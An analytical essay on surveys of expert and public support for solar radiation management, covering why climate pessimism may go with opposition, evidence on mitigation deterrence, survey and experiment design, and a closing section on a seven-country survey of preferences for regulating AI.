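Choices about small sums over a few months may reveal little about how someone weighs harm to millions of people over decades. A person who needs money soon will also look impatient, whatever they think about the future of the climate. Cherry and colleagues do not report how much damage respondents expected at home or worldwide, so the results cannot show whether risk-averse people fear for their own country or for everyone.

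## Why pessimism about the world can go with opposition

Experts in the 2015 survey were less supportive of SRM if they expected severe damage worldwide or had little confidence in national pledges. The simple cost-benefit model predicts the opposite, but it assumes that pessimists and optimists expect the same side effects from SRM. A pessimist who expects worse side effects can weigh costs and benefits carefully and still oppose SRM.

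### When the signs reverse

Suppose that people who expect more global damage also expect worse global side effects, with k extra units of side effects for each extra unit of damage. One more unit of global damage then adds (1 − m)·e·wG to the benefit of SRM and k·wG to its cost. The weight wG cancels out, so pessimism about the world lowers support once

k > (1 − m)·e

With m = 0.4 and e = 0.5, as in the earlier example, the threshold is 0.3, which is easy to exceed. The resident of country A expected global damage of 6 and global side effects of 3. If a neighbour expects twice as much of both (so that k = 0.5), the expected benefit is 3.18 instead of 2.64, but the expected cost is 3.20 instead of 2.30. The neighbour therefore narrowly opposes SRM.

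Confidence in mitigation can change sign in a similar way. Each unit of m reduces the benefit by e·(wL·DL + wG·DG). If confidence also lowers the total side effects a person expects, by q per unit of m, it raises support once

q > e·(wL·DL + wG·DG)

The threshold is 4.4 for A's resident and 2.3 for B's. This condition is harder to meet. If A's resident raised m from 0.4 to 0.5, their expected side effects would have to fall by more than 0.44, or about a fifth. For B's resident, who expects less damage, a fall of a tenth would be enough.

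Both links could arise without bias. If emission cuts failed, SRM would have to be larger and last longer, which would tend to worsen its side effects. A pessimist may therefore have a much bigger programme in mind than an optimist.

The size of the programme could also explain why expecting damage at home had the opposite effect. The amount of SRM needed depends on how much the whole planet warms. Among people who expect the same global damage, those who expect more at home mostly think their country is more exposed, which gives them no reason to expect a larger programme. If home side effects rose with home damage at a rate above 0.3, these people would oppose SRM too. The 2015 survey did not ask what side effects respondents expected, so this explanation is untested.

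### A general factor of doom

In *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Heninger (2022) guessed instead that each expert has an overall sense of how bad climate change will be and answers specific questions from that. Someone with a strong sense of doom would say that damage will be severe, pledges will fail and geoengineering is a bad idea, without considering how the three are related. Heninger was writing for AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, and wondered whether beliefs about AI follow the same pattern.

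Heninger compared the general factor of doom to the halo effect, in which one good or bad impression of a person or brand influences every other judgement about it, and to mood affiliation, in which people respond to the mood an argument creates instead of its content. He thought the general factor of doom was less emotional than either bias, because people can give detailed arguments for a uniformly bleak future. He was suspicious because so many separate questions seemed to get equally bleak answers.

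He proposed asking people several questions that all concern climate harm but have no obvious connection:

- How much would the Asian monsoon weaken with 1 °C of warming?
- How many people would a 50 cm rise in sea level displace?
- How much carbon dioxide will the United States emit in 2040?
- How would plants grow if particles in the stratosphere scattered 2% of sunlight?

If people who gave a gloomy answer to one question tended to give gloomy answers to all of them, that would be evidence of a general factor. The questions are well chosen because all except the one on US emissions specify the size of the change, so someone who expects rapid warming has no reason to give gloomier answers to the other three. But a correlation could also come from a shared source, such as the same alarming reports.

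Heninger did not run this test on climate experts, but Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger's analysis of which respondents were optimistic about their own country provides a partial check. People who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about their own country. A general factor would produce this pattern, but so would the reasonable belief that a badly damaged world probably includes one's own country. Among people with the same expectations for the world, confidence in pledges had no connection with expectations for their own country. Confidence that countries would cut emissions without a new agreement went with optimism about their own country among negotiators, but with pessimism about it among scientists. If a single factor were behind all these answers, optimism on one question should have gone with optimism on the others. The check is only partial because holding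 expectations for the world fixed removes much of any general factor.

*Do climate engineering experts display moral-hazard behaviour?* (Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz, 2018) provides further evidence against a halo effect among experts. It compared the views of 253 climate and geoengineering researchers with those of 1,617 German laypeople. If overall feelings about SAI determined people's answers, those who rated its risks as large would rate its benefits as small. Laypeople showed this pattern, with a correlation of −0.37 between their risk and benefit ratings, but among experts the correlation was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. However, more than nine in ten experts rated the risks as somewhat or very large, so there was little variation in which a correlation could appear. General pessimism about the climate could also exist without a halo effect around SAI.

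If general pessimism makes people oppose SRM, people who are pessimistic about their own country should oppose it too. Heninger's account can still be right if the question about the world captured most of this general pessimism, so that the question about people's own country mainly reflected that country's circumstances. But general pessimism cannot explain why support was higher in countries with larger projected economic losses, so national self-interest may also have influenced the answers.

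### Distrust of institutions

SRM would need governments to cooperate for a century or more. Someone who expects them to break their promises on emissions may also expect them to run SRM badly or use it selfishly. This distrust is the most direct explanation for the result on pledges, because it lowers m and raises the expected side effects.

Many opponents of solar geoengineering say they oppose it because they doubt the world could govern it well. HOLO's *Experts Call for a Solar Geoengineering Ban* quotes an open letter from 60 policy experts who argued that the world could not govern deployment fairly, inclusively and effectively. By contrast, according to *It's not the climate, stupid*, existing research broadly presumes that a benign global planner would run solar geoengineering and use it only to counter climate change. Anyone who rejects that presumption will expect worse side effects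 than existing models show.

Distrust can also lead to opposition without any climate pessimism. *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, an essay in Breakthrough Journal, argues that deaths from climate extremes have fallen dramatically and that people have become more resilient. It still opposes SRM, partly on the grounds that deployment is far more likely in a fake emergency than in a real one. A general factor of doom cannot explain this combination of views, though a single essay does not show how common it is.

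In the 2015 survey, the link between confidence in pledges and support for SRM research came almost entirely from the negotiators. Each additional point on the confidence scale was associated with 21 percentage points more support among negotiators and a statistically insignificant 4 points among scientists. Negotiators may judge SRM by how well they think the UN process works. But because their job is to promote international agreements, they may also speak favourably of both pledges and new research programmes, whatever they privately expect.

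Distrust explains the result on global damage less well. Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger's model compared people with equal confidence in pledges, and those who expected severe global damage were still 19 points less supportive of research. If distrust caused this gap, it must be a kind that the pledge questions did not measure, such as the fear that one powerful state would act alone.

The two researchers tested a related explanation, that people generalise from their experience of government. Experts who think about the world might expect SRM to go wrong because international cooperation is hard, while those who think about their own country might be more hopeful because national governments are better at getting things done. If so, the effects of global and home damage should differ most in countries with effective governments.

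To check, they used the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which rate government effectiveness from −2.5 to 2.5. They repeated the analysis separately for respondents from countries rated above zero and those from countries rated at or below zero. The contrast was not clearly larger in the better-governed countries. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because splitting the sample made the estimates less precise, and a country's rating does not measure how much a particular delegate trusts its government, let alone international institutions.

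The published data would allow a better test of whether distrust of governments explains the result. If it does, support for SRM should depend much more on whether respondents expected countries to keep or strengthen their pledges than on whether they thought the pledges were sufficient.

### Fear of mitigation deterrence

Someone who is very worried about the world may oppose SRM because it could weaken emission cuts. To include this fear in the model, let d be the amount by which SRM lowers the chance that mitigation succeeds. The benefit of SRM becomes

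[(1 − m)·e − d·(1 − e)]·(wL·DL + wG·DG)

The new term, d·(1 − e), is the damage that mitigation would have prevented but SRM fails to remove. With this term included, A's resident would switch to opposing SRM if SRM lowered the chance of successful mitigation from 40% to 32%.

But this alone would not make pessimism lower A's support. Even if SRM eliminated any chance of successful mitigation, the term in square brackets would be 0.1, so more expected damage would still make SRM more attractive. The sign reverses only if d·(1 − e) exceeds (1 − m)·e. Since d cannot be larger than m, this requires m to be greater than e, which means A must think the chance that mitigation succeeds is greater than the share of damage that SRM would remove.

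Concern that SRM will deter emission cuts does not explain the result on pledges well. People who expect the cuts to fail anyway have little to lose from deterrence, so they should be the least opposed to SRM. But in 2015 they were more opposed than people who had confidence in the pledges.

Most experiments have found little sign that SRM deters individuals. In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) gave Americans information about SRM and then observed what they did with money they had earned in the study. The information had no significant effect, and equivalence tests indicated that any effect was too small to matter. (This appears to be the experiment with almost 2,300 participants that Erbach cites.) Merk and Wagner tested messages on about 340,000 Facebook users in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect*. Messages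 about geoengineering mostly had the same effect as ordinary climate messages on people's likelihood of supporting a large American environmental group, except when the framing or messenger was extreme.

In the clearest evidence of deterrence, Raimi and colleagues found in 2019 that a highly optimistic description of SAI could make Americans less supportive of policies to cut emissions, while a more moderate description had no such effect. Deterrence may therefore depend on who promotes SRM and how they describe it. If companies or politicians sell it as a cheap substitute for emission cuts, responses to neutral fact sheets will poorly predict how the public reacts.

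These studies tested people one at a time, but countries also react to what they expect other countries to do. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, with 120 American students who played for money in groups of three. In each round, every player received 100 tokens and could spend some on mitigation, which reduced the whole group's losses from a coming disaster. Over the first five rounds, the average player spent about 48.

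For the next ten rounds, about half of the players could also use solar geoengineering after seeing how much their group had spent on mitigation. Geoengineering was free but could not prevent all the losses. Each player preferred a different amount, and the highest amount anyone chose applied to the whole group. Players with this option spent an average of 41 tokens on mitigation, and those without it spent 33. Groups also used about 25% more geoengineering than was best for them, usually because of the player who wanted the most.

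Cherry and colleagues suggest that players may have spent more on mitigation to reduce the need for geoengineering, and so limit the harm a free driver could do to them. A country that feared another's SRM programme would have the same incentive. But no fossil fuel industry lobbied the players, and they did not have to stay in power while spending money on a benefit decades away. The game is evidence that mitigation deterrence is not inevitable, but it is weak evidence of how strong deterrence would be in national politics.

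Experts don't seem to have neglected mitigation either. Merk and colleagues asked their experts to divide a global climate budget up to 2030. On average, the experts gave 54% to mitigation and 5% to methods that reflect sunlight or otherwise change the planet's radiation. Specialists in these methods gave them about one percentage point more than other experts did, but did not give significantly less to mitigation. Merk and colleagues did not specify the total budget, so we cannot tell from the answers whether any of the experts would have spent less on climate policy overall.

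People may fear that geoengineering will deter emission cuts even if it never does, and their support depends on that fear. Corner and Pidgeon (2014), in *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the 'moral hazard' argument*, gave 610 people in Britain a fact sheet quoting an invented professor. In one version he warned that geoengineering would distract from emission cuts. In another he was pleased that people could carry on driving and flying, and in a third he made neither argument. Participants found the warning the most convincing, especially if they were less sceptical about climate change.

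Members of environmental groups and people who valued others' welfare more were more likely to think that politicians would neglect other climate policies. Sceptics were less likely to expect this, but more likely to say that geoengineering would weaken their own efforts. The people who cared most therefore feared that geoengineering would deter others from acting on climate change, which is consistent with the idea that this fear drives their opposition. However, reading the warning did not reduce support for geoengineering, perhaps because one paragraph from a stranger was too little to change anyone's mind.

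People can fear deterrence and still support SRM. Those in the Global South worry about deterrence more but are also more supportive of SRM. In Peace Magazine's *How People View Geoengineering*, Chad Baum, who led the 30-country survey, concludes that these supporters know the dangers but consider the climate threat even more severe.

An experiment could test this explanation by telling some respondents that SRM would begin only after countries had made deep emission cuts that they could not reverse. If fear of deterrence explains the opposition, this condition should persuade many of the people who expect severe global damage to support SRM. It would have much less effect on people who object to the technology itself.

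### Caution about tampering with the climate

People who think the climate is fragile have reason to fear both greenhouse gases and attempts to counteract them. In the model, this belief makes k large. CleanTechnica (2026) quotes critics who accuse private geoengineering companies of planning to "bash the climate with a whole new hammer" that would act on some of the climate's least understood parts. They also call SRM a diversion from burning less fossil fuel, so their opposition combines caution with a fear of deterrence.

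Knowledge may make people more cautious. Among Merk and colleagues' respondents, 59% of experts rated the risks of SAI as very large, compared with 46% of laypeople. Experts were also more likely to say that they did not know how large the risks or benefits were. If the experts who know most about the climate are also the most worried about it, their caution could produce the pattern found in 2015. The 2015 analysis accounted for whether respondents had trained in the natural sciences, but that is only a rough measure of how much they knew about SRM.

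A person's political outlook could also explain both attitudes. Corner and Pidgeon cite a British survey in which the strongest opponents of geoengineering tended to be egalitarians, who want a more equal society and think unregulated markets create inequality. People who favour free markets are more likely to be sceptical about climate change. Egalitarians might therefore worry more about the climate and dislike SRM more, without either attitude causing the other.

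Evidence from the public mostly goes against this explanation. *Exposure to climate change information predicts public support for solar geoengineering* reports that people in Singapore and the United States who had seen more information about climate change were more supportive of SRM. In Corner and Pidgeon's experiment, climate sceptics were slightly less favourable to geoengineering than other people. Fritz and colleagues also found more support among people who worried more. If caution explains the experts' opposition, it must depend on something most of the public lacks, most likely detailed knowledge of the side effects.

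Heninger's questions could help to separate caution from a general sense of doom. Someone who thinks nature is fragile would expect warming to weaken the monsoon severely and the scattering of sunlight to harm plants, but would have no reason to expect high American emissions in 2040. Someone with a general sense of doom would give gloomy answers to all the questions.

Researchers could also ask pessimists about an imaginary form of SRM with no side effects. If the pessimists accepted it, their objection would be to the expected harm. If they still refused, they might object to tampering with nature as such, or fear what governments would do with the technology.

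### Harm close to home

People may care more about harm to their own country. Someone who imagines a failed harvest or a flooded city at home may think about what could help soon, while the phrase "global living conditions" may bring to mind principles such as fairness between countries.

In the model, this preference alone cannot make the effect of global damage negative, so it must be combined with another factor, such as larger expected side effects or distrust. This combination is plausible, since a delegate could think SRM is bad for the world and still want it for a country in serious danger.

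It is less clear that vivid images of harm are responsible. Most delegates have probably never seen the economic projections that also predicted their support. Negotiators also have a professional duty to put their country first, which might explain why the effect of home-country damage on inclusion and deployment was clear only among them.

Researchers could distinguish duty from personal concern by asking some delegates to answer for their government and others for themselves. If duty is the reason, damage to their own country should matter much less in the personal answers. Researchers could also test whether vivid harm matters by interviewing the same people before and after a disaster in their country. If it does, their support should rise even if their forecasts for the country stay the same.

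### Why the survey cannot settle it

In the simple model, the effect of global damage on support is wG·[(1 − m)·e − k]. If the model is roughly right, the negative result from 2015 implies that k was usually larger than (1 − m)·e, but it does not show why. General doom, distrust, caution and the expectation of a larger SRM programme would all increase k, and the reasons could differ between experts. The role of confidence in pledges is unclear for the same reason, because distrust and programme size could both link it to expected side effects.

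More data of the same kind would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't solve this problem. To find out which belief matters, researchers would have to measure the side effects people expect, or randomly vary only one feature of an SRM proposal. Sugiyama and colleagues' experiment came close to the second approach, but it changed two features at once.

Pessimists may also prefer other remedies. *Determining our climate policy future* (Sovacool, Baum and Low, 2022) surveyed 74 specialists in carbon removal and SRM. More than 90% said that limiting climate change to a safe level would require carbon removal, so few thought emission cuts would be enough. But almost two thirds said SRM would not be necessary. People who expect carbon removal to work would see less damage left for SRM to prevent, and so less reason to accept its risks.

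Pessimists' opposition to SRM is therefore not necessarily irrational. Of the explanations considered here, only the general factor of doom implies that they have made a mistake, which is to base their beliefs about separate questions on one overall impression. The others require only that pessimists expect more harm from SRM than optimists do, or that they object to it on principle. Judging whether their expectations are accurate requires evidence about the climate and governments, which correlations between survey answers cannot provide.

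## How such surveys are made and where they mislead

Anyone who surveys opinion on SRM has to decide whom to ask, what to tell them about the technology, how to measure the harm they expect, how to ask whether they support it, and how to estimate the link between expected harm and support. Mistakes at any of these steps can distort the result, and a larger sample corrects only some of them.

### Whom to ask

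A survey company can sample the public using quotas for age, sex and region. Elites are harder to sample because nobody has a complete list of the people who influence decisions on SRM. Researchers build their own lists from conference attendance, publications or personal contacts, and most people on them do not reply. In the two large surveys of climate delegates, only about one in twenty invitees took part.

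A low response rate doesn't bias a survey if the people who reply think like those who don't, but small differences in willingness to reply can bias it a lot. Suppose that 40% of delegates support SRM, and that 7% of supporters reply but only 3.5% of the others. Supporters would then make up 57% of the sample. Sending ten times as many invitations would shrink the margin of error but leave this bias unchanged.

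Self-selection can also create a link between unrelated attitudes. Suppose that half of all delegates are very worried about the world and half support SRM, with no connection between the two. If 6% of those who are worried, supportive or both reply, but only 3% of those who are neither, then 50% of worried respondents will support SRM, compared with 67% of unworried ones. Worry would seem to lower support by 17 percentage points even though it has no effect. This is most likely when the invitation mentions SRM. The invitation to the 2015 survey did not, so such self-selection probably does not explain the negative effect of global damage.

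Some researchers question a few experts in depth instead. For *Eliciting Mental Models for Understanding Reasoning for and Against Solar Geoengineering Research*, Rothman, Aminpour and colleagues (2023) drew up a pool of just over 250 scholars from publications on SAI. They added the first signatories of the academic call for a non-use agreement to include opponents who had never published on the subject. Ten scholars answered questions about 61 possible causal links between 22 concepts, then each corrected a map of their own reasoning in an interview.

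Scholars who thought that emission cuts and carbon removal were less likely to keep warming below 1.5 or 2 °C tended to support laboratory research more. This fits the simple model's prediction but is the opposite of the 2015 result on national pledges. However, with ten people, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, and Rothman and colleagues warn against generalising. Interviews like these can uncover reasons that a questionnaire would miss, but they can't show how common those reasons are.

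### What to tell respondents

Most people know almost nothing about SRM when a survey begins. In Resources' *Nature vs Unnature*, Kaitlin Raimi says that 80% of people have never heard of solar geoengineering, so people have few preconceptions about it. *Like artificial trees?* (Corner and Pidgeon, 2014) found that 26% of 412 people in Britain had heard the term "geoengineering", but fewer than 2% said they knew at least a fair amount about it.

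What people say they know is not always reliable. In the four-country survey by Sugiyama and colleagues, 71% of Indians and 53% of Filipinos said they knew at least a little about climate engineering, compared with 27% of Australians and 18% of Japanese. Yet the Indian and Filipino respondents understood the survey's scenarios no better than the others did. Some may have been overconfident or thinking of another technology, such as weather modification. Delegates start with more knowledge. In the survey by Cherry and colleagues, 82% of the delegates who finished the questionnaire said they were at least slightly informed about SAI.

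Researchers therefore have to describe SRM to most respondents, who then form an opinion within minutes. Several experiments have tested how much the description matters by giving different versions to randomly chosen groups.

Corner and Pidgeon told one group that SAI would imitate a volcano and that machines for capturing carbon dioxide would act like artificial trees. The other group read a technical description. The first group supported geoengineering more, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the wording accounted for about 1% of the variation in support. A joint test of support and two other general attitudes found no significant effect. In the United States, Mahajan, Tingley and Wagner (2019) described solar geoengineering as natural or unnatural, and the description made no difference to support for research or use. Comparisons with nature therefore seem to have a small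 effect at most.

Information about risks has a much larger effect. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2022), in *How Negative Frames Can Undermine Public Support for Studying Solar Geoengineering*, randomly assigned 1,075 Americans to read one of eight short articles. The control article only defined solar geoengineering. Others added that it could be a fast and relatively cheap way to buy time, that it could cause droughts and famines and harm the ozone layer, or both. They measured support for a research programme on a scale from 1 to 7 that combined views on funding with expectations about the consequences of research.

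Reading about the benefits did not significantly change support, but reading about the risks lowered it by 0.85 points. People who read both messages were 0.60 points less supportive than the control group, although people in an earlier test had rated the two messages as about equally effective. Adding a paragraph on the value of scientific research more than halved the effect of the risks.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The headline on the risks article was "Controversial report recommends studying solar geoengineering", while the headline on the benefits article credited "Top American scientists", so part of the difference may come from the headlines. The combined article always put the risks last, where readers may have remembered them better. Even so, a description that gives both sides equal space can reduce support compared with a bare definition. Surveys that explain the arguments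 for and against SRM will therefore tend to find less support than surveys that only define it.

Levels of support are hard to compare across surveys. Mahajan and colleagues found in 2016 that 81% of Americans supported research on solar geoengineering. *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States* (Buck, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found more opposition than support. Opinion may have changed in between, but different questions and descriptions could also explain much of the gap.

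A description that lowers support changes the link between expected harm and support only if it lowers some people's support more than others'. For instance, a warning about droughts might especially deter people in dry countries, who may also expect the most damage from climate change.

### How to measure expected harm

Researchers should ask about climate damage before they mention SRM, because reading about SRM can change what people believe about the climate. Bolsen and colleagues describe an experiment by Raimi's team in which American conservatives and moderates read one of three short articles about solar geoengineering. All three groups expressed weaker belief in climate change than people who had read no article. Other experiments found the opposite among conservatives or people with individualistic values. In either case, if the questions about damage came last, the answers would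 partly measure reactions to SRM. The 2015 questionnaire put the questions about damage first.

Respondents should also judge their own country and the rest of the world separately, because "the world" includes their own country, and China or India, for example, is a substantial part of the world. The survey should then ask about the side effects of SRM in the same two places.

Answers such as "very negative" can mean different things to different people. One person might use the phrase for a 5% loss of national income and another only for the collapse of the state. Questions about concrete outcomes, such as the chance that a country's harvests will fall by a fifth by 2060, would make answers easier to compare but would be harder for people who have never thought about the subject.

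### How to ask for support

Emergency questions usually tell respondents that mitigation has failed, and often that SRM would help. Accepting SRM on those terms does not show that a respondent expects an emergency or thinks SRM would work. Sugiyama and colleagues gave the same people conditional and unconditional statements, and these shares agreed strongly or somewhat.

| | India | Philippines | Australia | Japan |
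|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use it as soon as possible | 79% | 72% | 48% | 35% |
| Accept it if it would help to avert massive and irreversible impacts | 84% | 88% | 67% | 54% |
| Accept it if it would give more time to cut emissions | 84% | 88% | 61% | 45% |

The promise of averting a catastrophe raised agreement by 16 to 19 points everywhere except India, where agreement was already high. In Japan, it turned a minority into a majority, so a headline that "most Japanese support SRM" would be true for only one of the two statements.

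Agree-or-disagree questions can also mislead because some people agree with almost anything. In the same survey, respondents who understood the scenario better were slightly less likely to agree that nobody should ever use SRM (a correlation of about 0.19), but understanding was almost unrelated to support for immediate use. Some of the agreement with "never" may therefore have come from careless readers. Asking respondents to choose between two opposing statements would reduce this problem.

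Researchers would learn more by asking people how much they would support an intervention under several conditions, for example with emission cuts on schedule, behind schedule or abandoned. The differences between a person's answers would show how far their support depends on mitigation, which a single question about an emergency cannot show.

### Expectations that rise and fall together

People who expect severe damage to the world usually expect it at home too, so few respondents help researchers separate the effects of the two expectations. If the 30% of respondents who expected severe damage at home in 2015 were all among the 49% who expected it worldwide, the correlation (r) between the two answers would be 0.67. The variance of each estimated effect grows with 1/(1 − r²). At that correlation, the 447 people in the model for inclusion in negotiations would provide about as much information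 on each effect as 250 people whose two expectations were unrelated.

With complete overlap, both estimates would also depend on the same small group, the 19% (about 85 people) who expected severe damage worldwide but not at home. The effect of home damage would come from comparing them with people who expected both, and the effect of global damage from comparing them with people who expected neither. If these 85 people disliked SRM for some unrelated reason, the effect of home damage would look more positive and the effect of global damage more negative, which is the pattern Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger found. The overlap was probably incomplete, and the economic projections separately support the effect of home damage, but not that of global damage.

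The same estimates can also be read in more than one way. The 2015 effects on support for research were 25H − 19G, where H stands for severe damage at home and G for severe damage worldwide. In this version, fear for the world puts people off SRM. The effects can also be written as 22(H − G) + 3(H + G), which fits the data equally well. In this second version, people care about their country's relative position. They support research mainly when they expect their own country to suffer more than the world does, and general alarm has hardly any effect.

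### Comparing countries

Many studies compare the Global South with the Global North and attribute the difference in support to climate damage. But people in the South are also poorer and younger on average, and southern delegates trust the governance of SAI more. Optimism about the technology also differs, as in the four-country survey by Sugiyama and colleagues.

| Agreed strongly or somewhat | India | Philippines | Australia | Japan |
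|---|---|---|---|---|
| With enough research, it will turn out to be safe and effective | 84% | 81% | 51% | 43% |
| It is natural | 62% | 46% | 24% | 22% |

An Indian respondent may therefore support SRM because of the heat, because of trust in engineers, or both. Knowing only that the respondent lives in the Global South does not help us tell which.

Controlling for the other differences helps only partly. When Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger added income per head to their model, the estimated effect of losing all national output fell from 19 to 11 points for inclusion and from 36 to 23 for research. Poor countries tend to have the worst projections, so the data contain little information for separating the effect of income from that of projected losses.

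Controlling for a variable can also remove part of a real effect. In the British experiment on natural comparisons, the estimated effect of the wording fell by more than half and was no longer significant once Corner and Pidgeon controlled for how natural people considered geoengineering. But the wording may well have worked by making geoengineering seem more natural. Controlling for income in the 2015 model may likewise have removed part of the effect of home damage.

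Interviewing more people in each country does little to solve this problem. Suppose a survey covers 1,000 people in each of 30 countries, and 5% of the variation in support lies between countries. For a characteristic that everyone in a country shares, such as projected losses, the 30,000 interviews provide about as much information as 590 independent ones. A model can't reliably separate the effects of income, age, trust, optimism and expected damage with only 30 countries, and can't separate them at all with four.

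Researchers can avoid much of this by comparing people within one country, such as residents of a flood-prone coast and residents of a safe inland region. Both groups share the same government and national income, but they may still differ in wealth or politics. The comparison also tests how people respond to damage to their region, which they may weigh differently from damage to their country.

### Experiments and deliberative groups

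In an information experiment, researchers give randomly chosen respondents a piece of information, such as a severe forecast for their country, and compare them with respondents who didn't receive it. Because the groups are random, general pessimism and distrust should be equally common in both, so any reliable difference in support must come from the forecast.

A forecast may change support through a belief other than the one it was meant to change. Suppose it makes 20% of readers newly expect severe damage at home and raises overall support by 3 points. That implies an average increase of 15 points among those readers, but only if the forecast affected support in no other way. If it also made readers expect worse damage worldwide, the calculation would mix the two effects. Researchers can check for this by asking readers about both expectations afterwards. Even if only the intended belief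 changed, the result would apply to a belief formed minutes earlier, and convictions that a negotiator has held for twenty years may affect support differently.

In conjoint experiments, respondents judge or choose between proposals with several features that vary at random, so researchers can compare the influence of each feature. A preprint, *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2024), used this method with 2,000 American voters. It varied the party of the source and whether the message presented solar geoengineering as a complement to other climate policies, a substitute for them or a moral hazard. The party of the source strongly influenced trust and support, and outweighed any effect of the message.

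Bolsen and colleagues had found in 2021 that their articles affected Republicans and Democrats in much the same way. The two findings are compatible because the earlier articles did not come from a party. In a survey of negotiators, the country proposing an SRM programme might matter as much as the party did for these voters, so the proposals should either name the country and vary it, or make clear that it is the same in every version.

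Conjoint experiments are good at ranking the features of a proposal, such as its cost, sponsor and side effects, by how much they affect support. However, respondents choose between imaginary programmes and don't bear the consequences. Combining features at random can also produce implausible scenarios, such as a worldwide catastrophe that spares every large country, which respondents may not take seriously.

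People in deliberative groups learn about SRM and discuss it for hours or days, so their opinions are more considered than answers to a questionnaire. In the US forums described in CSPO (2019), fewer than 20% of the groups favoured research on SAI. Participants insisted on transparency and preferred methods that seemed more natural.

Organisers can influence these discussions too. In British discussion groups in 2010, facilitators told participants that releasing sulphur particles into the stratosphere (SAI) was "no different to a volcano". SAI was among the most popular forms of SRM in those groups. Corner and Pidgeon caution that the descriptions may have introduced the idea of naturalness. The American and British groups differed in other ways, so comparing them does not prove that the volcano description caused the difference in support.

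Deliberation is useful for finding out which reasons matter to people once they understand the subject. It is much less useful for measuring the effect of expected damage, because participants influence one another, so a study of 400 people in 40 groups has closer to 40 independent observations than 400. Some teams combine methods, as Buck and colleagues did with 64 interviews, 10 focus groups and a survey of 3,076 people. They also studied the belief that somebody is already modifying the atmosphere to fight global warming. People who believe this could understand a question about future research quite differently from those who don't.

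### Varying home and global damage at random

An experiment could separate the effects of home and global damage on support by assigning both at random. Each respondent would read a description of 2060 in which climate damage is mild or severe in their own country, and mild or severe in the rest of the world, with the four combinations equally common. Respondents would then say whether they supported SAI. All four versions would describe the same SRM programme, with the same side effects and the same progress on emissions, because people who read about severe global damage might otherwise imagine a larger and more dangerous programme.

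The main effect of home damage is the difference in support between everyone who read "severe at home" and everyone who read "mild at home". To detect a difference d, the number of people needed at each level is

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the baseline support. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.05, n is about 1,570 per group, or 3,140 people in all. The same people can be used to test the main effect of global damage, since each also reads one of its two levels.

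An interaction means that the effect of home damage depends on global damage. Suppose severe damage at home raised support by 2.5 points when global damage was mild and by 7.5 points when global damage was severe. The main effect, their average, would be 5 points, and the interaction, their difference, would also be 5 points. Detecting the interaction takes about 12,500 people, four times as many as detecting the main effect, because each of the two effects is estimated from only half the sample and their uncertainties add up.

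Elite surveys of 600 to 900 people are far too small for either test. With one answer per person, they could reliably detect only main effects of about 9 to 11 points or more and interactions of about 19 to 23 points or more. The 2015 estimates for research were large enough to detect in such an experiment, but those for emergency deployment were at or below the detection limit.

Small samples also exaggerate the effects that reach statistical significance. With 700 people and a true effect of 5 points, the experiment would have only about a one-in-four chance of a significant result. An estimate would have to exceed 7.4 points to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction would overstate the effect by at least about half.

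Researchers could collect more data from each expert by showing them several scenarios. If 700 delegates each judged five, the 3,500 answers might be enough to detect a 5-point main effect, provided the first scenario did not influence later answers and the effect did not vary too much from person to person. Detecting the interaction would require about 18 scenarios per delegate, which few would finish. It would be more practical to test the interaction on the public and only the main effects on elites.

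Random assignment would prevent self-selection from creating a false link between damage and support, because respondents would receive their scenario only after agreeing to take part. The delegates who reply might still differ from those who don't, and their reactions to an imagined catastrophe might not match what they would do in a real one.

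## Perceived harm from AI and support for regulating it

In surveys, people who consider artificial intelligence riskier tend to want stricter regulation of it. By contrast, climate experts who expected severe global damage were less supportive of SRM in 2015. These findings are compatible because imposing safety rules on a technology is far less dangerous than putting particles in the stratosphere.

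### A seven-country experiment

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey company Dynata recruited at least 2,000 people in each country in December 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education.

Each respondent compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in three features:

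- their purpose, which was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation
- who would develop the rules, either government authorities or technology firms
- whether the rules would apply at the national or the international level.

Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both on a scale from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 7 ("strongly support").

Respondents chose proposals for safety about 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points each. The preference for safety was similar in all three areas, at 14 points for warfare and 12 each for policing and the workplace.

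The 12-point difference understates how often respondents chose safety over innovation, because both proposals had the same purpose in three out of seven pairs. When the purposes differed, the figures imply that respondents chose safety about 61% of the time. In the ratings, safety scored only 0.2 points higher than innovation on the seven-point scale. Even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint, so most respondents seem to have welcomed regulation of either kind.

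About 39% of respondents failed an attention check that required them to select only "Radio" and "TikTok" from a list of news sources. Excluding these respondents made little difference to the results.

The wording is a bigger limitation. Few people would object to "people's safety against AI harms", and the proposals left out any trade-offs. Respondents read a short, balanced introduction to the benefits and risks of AI in each area, but they never had to decide how much economic growth, for example, they would give up to be safer.

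### Risk, unpredictability and personal effects

Lundgren and Tallberg predicted in advance that three beliefs about AI would correlate with a stronger preference for safety. They measured each belief on a seven-point scale.

| Belief | What respondents judged | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Whether AI presents "an opportunity or a risk to human society" | Human society |
| Unpredictability | How predictable the consequences of AI are for human society | Human society |
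| Personal effect | Whether the effect of AI on them, in each of the three areas, will be mainly positive or negative | The respondent |

For each belief, they compared people on either side of the midpoint and left out those who chose it. As predicted, the preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity, among those who found its consequences unpredictable, and among those who expected it to affect them badly.

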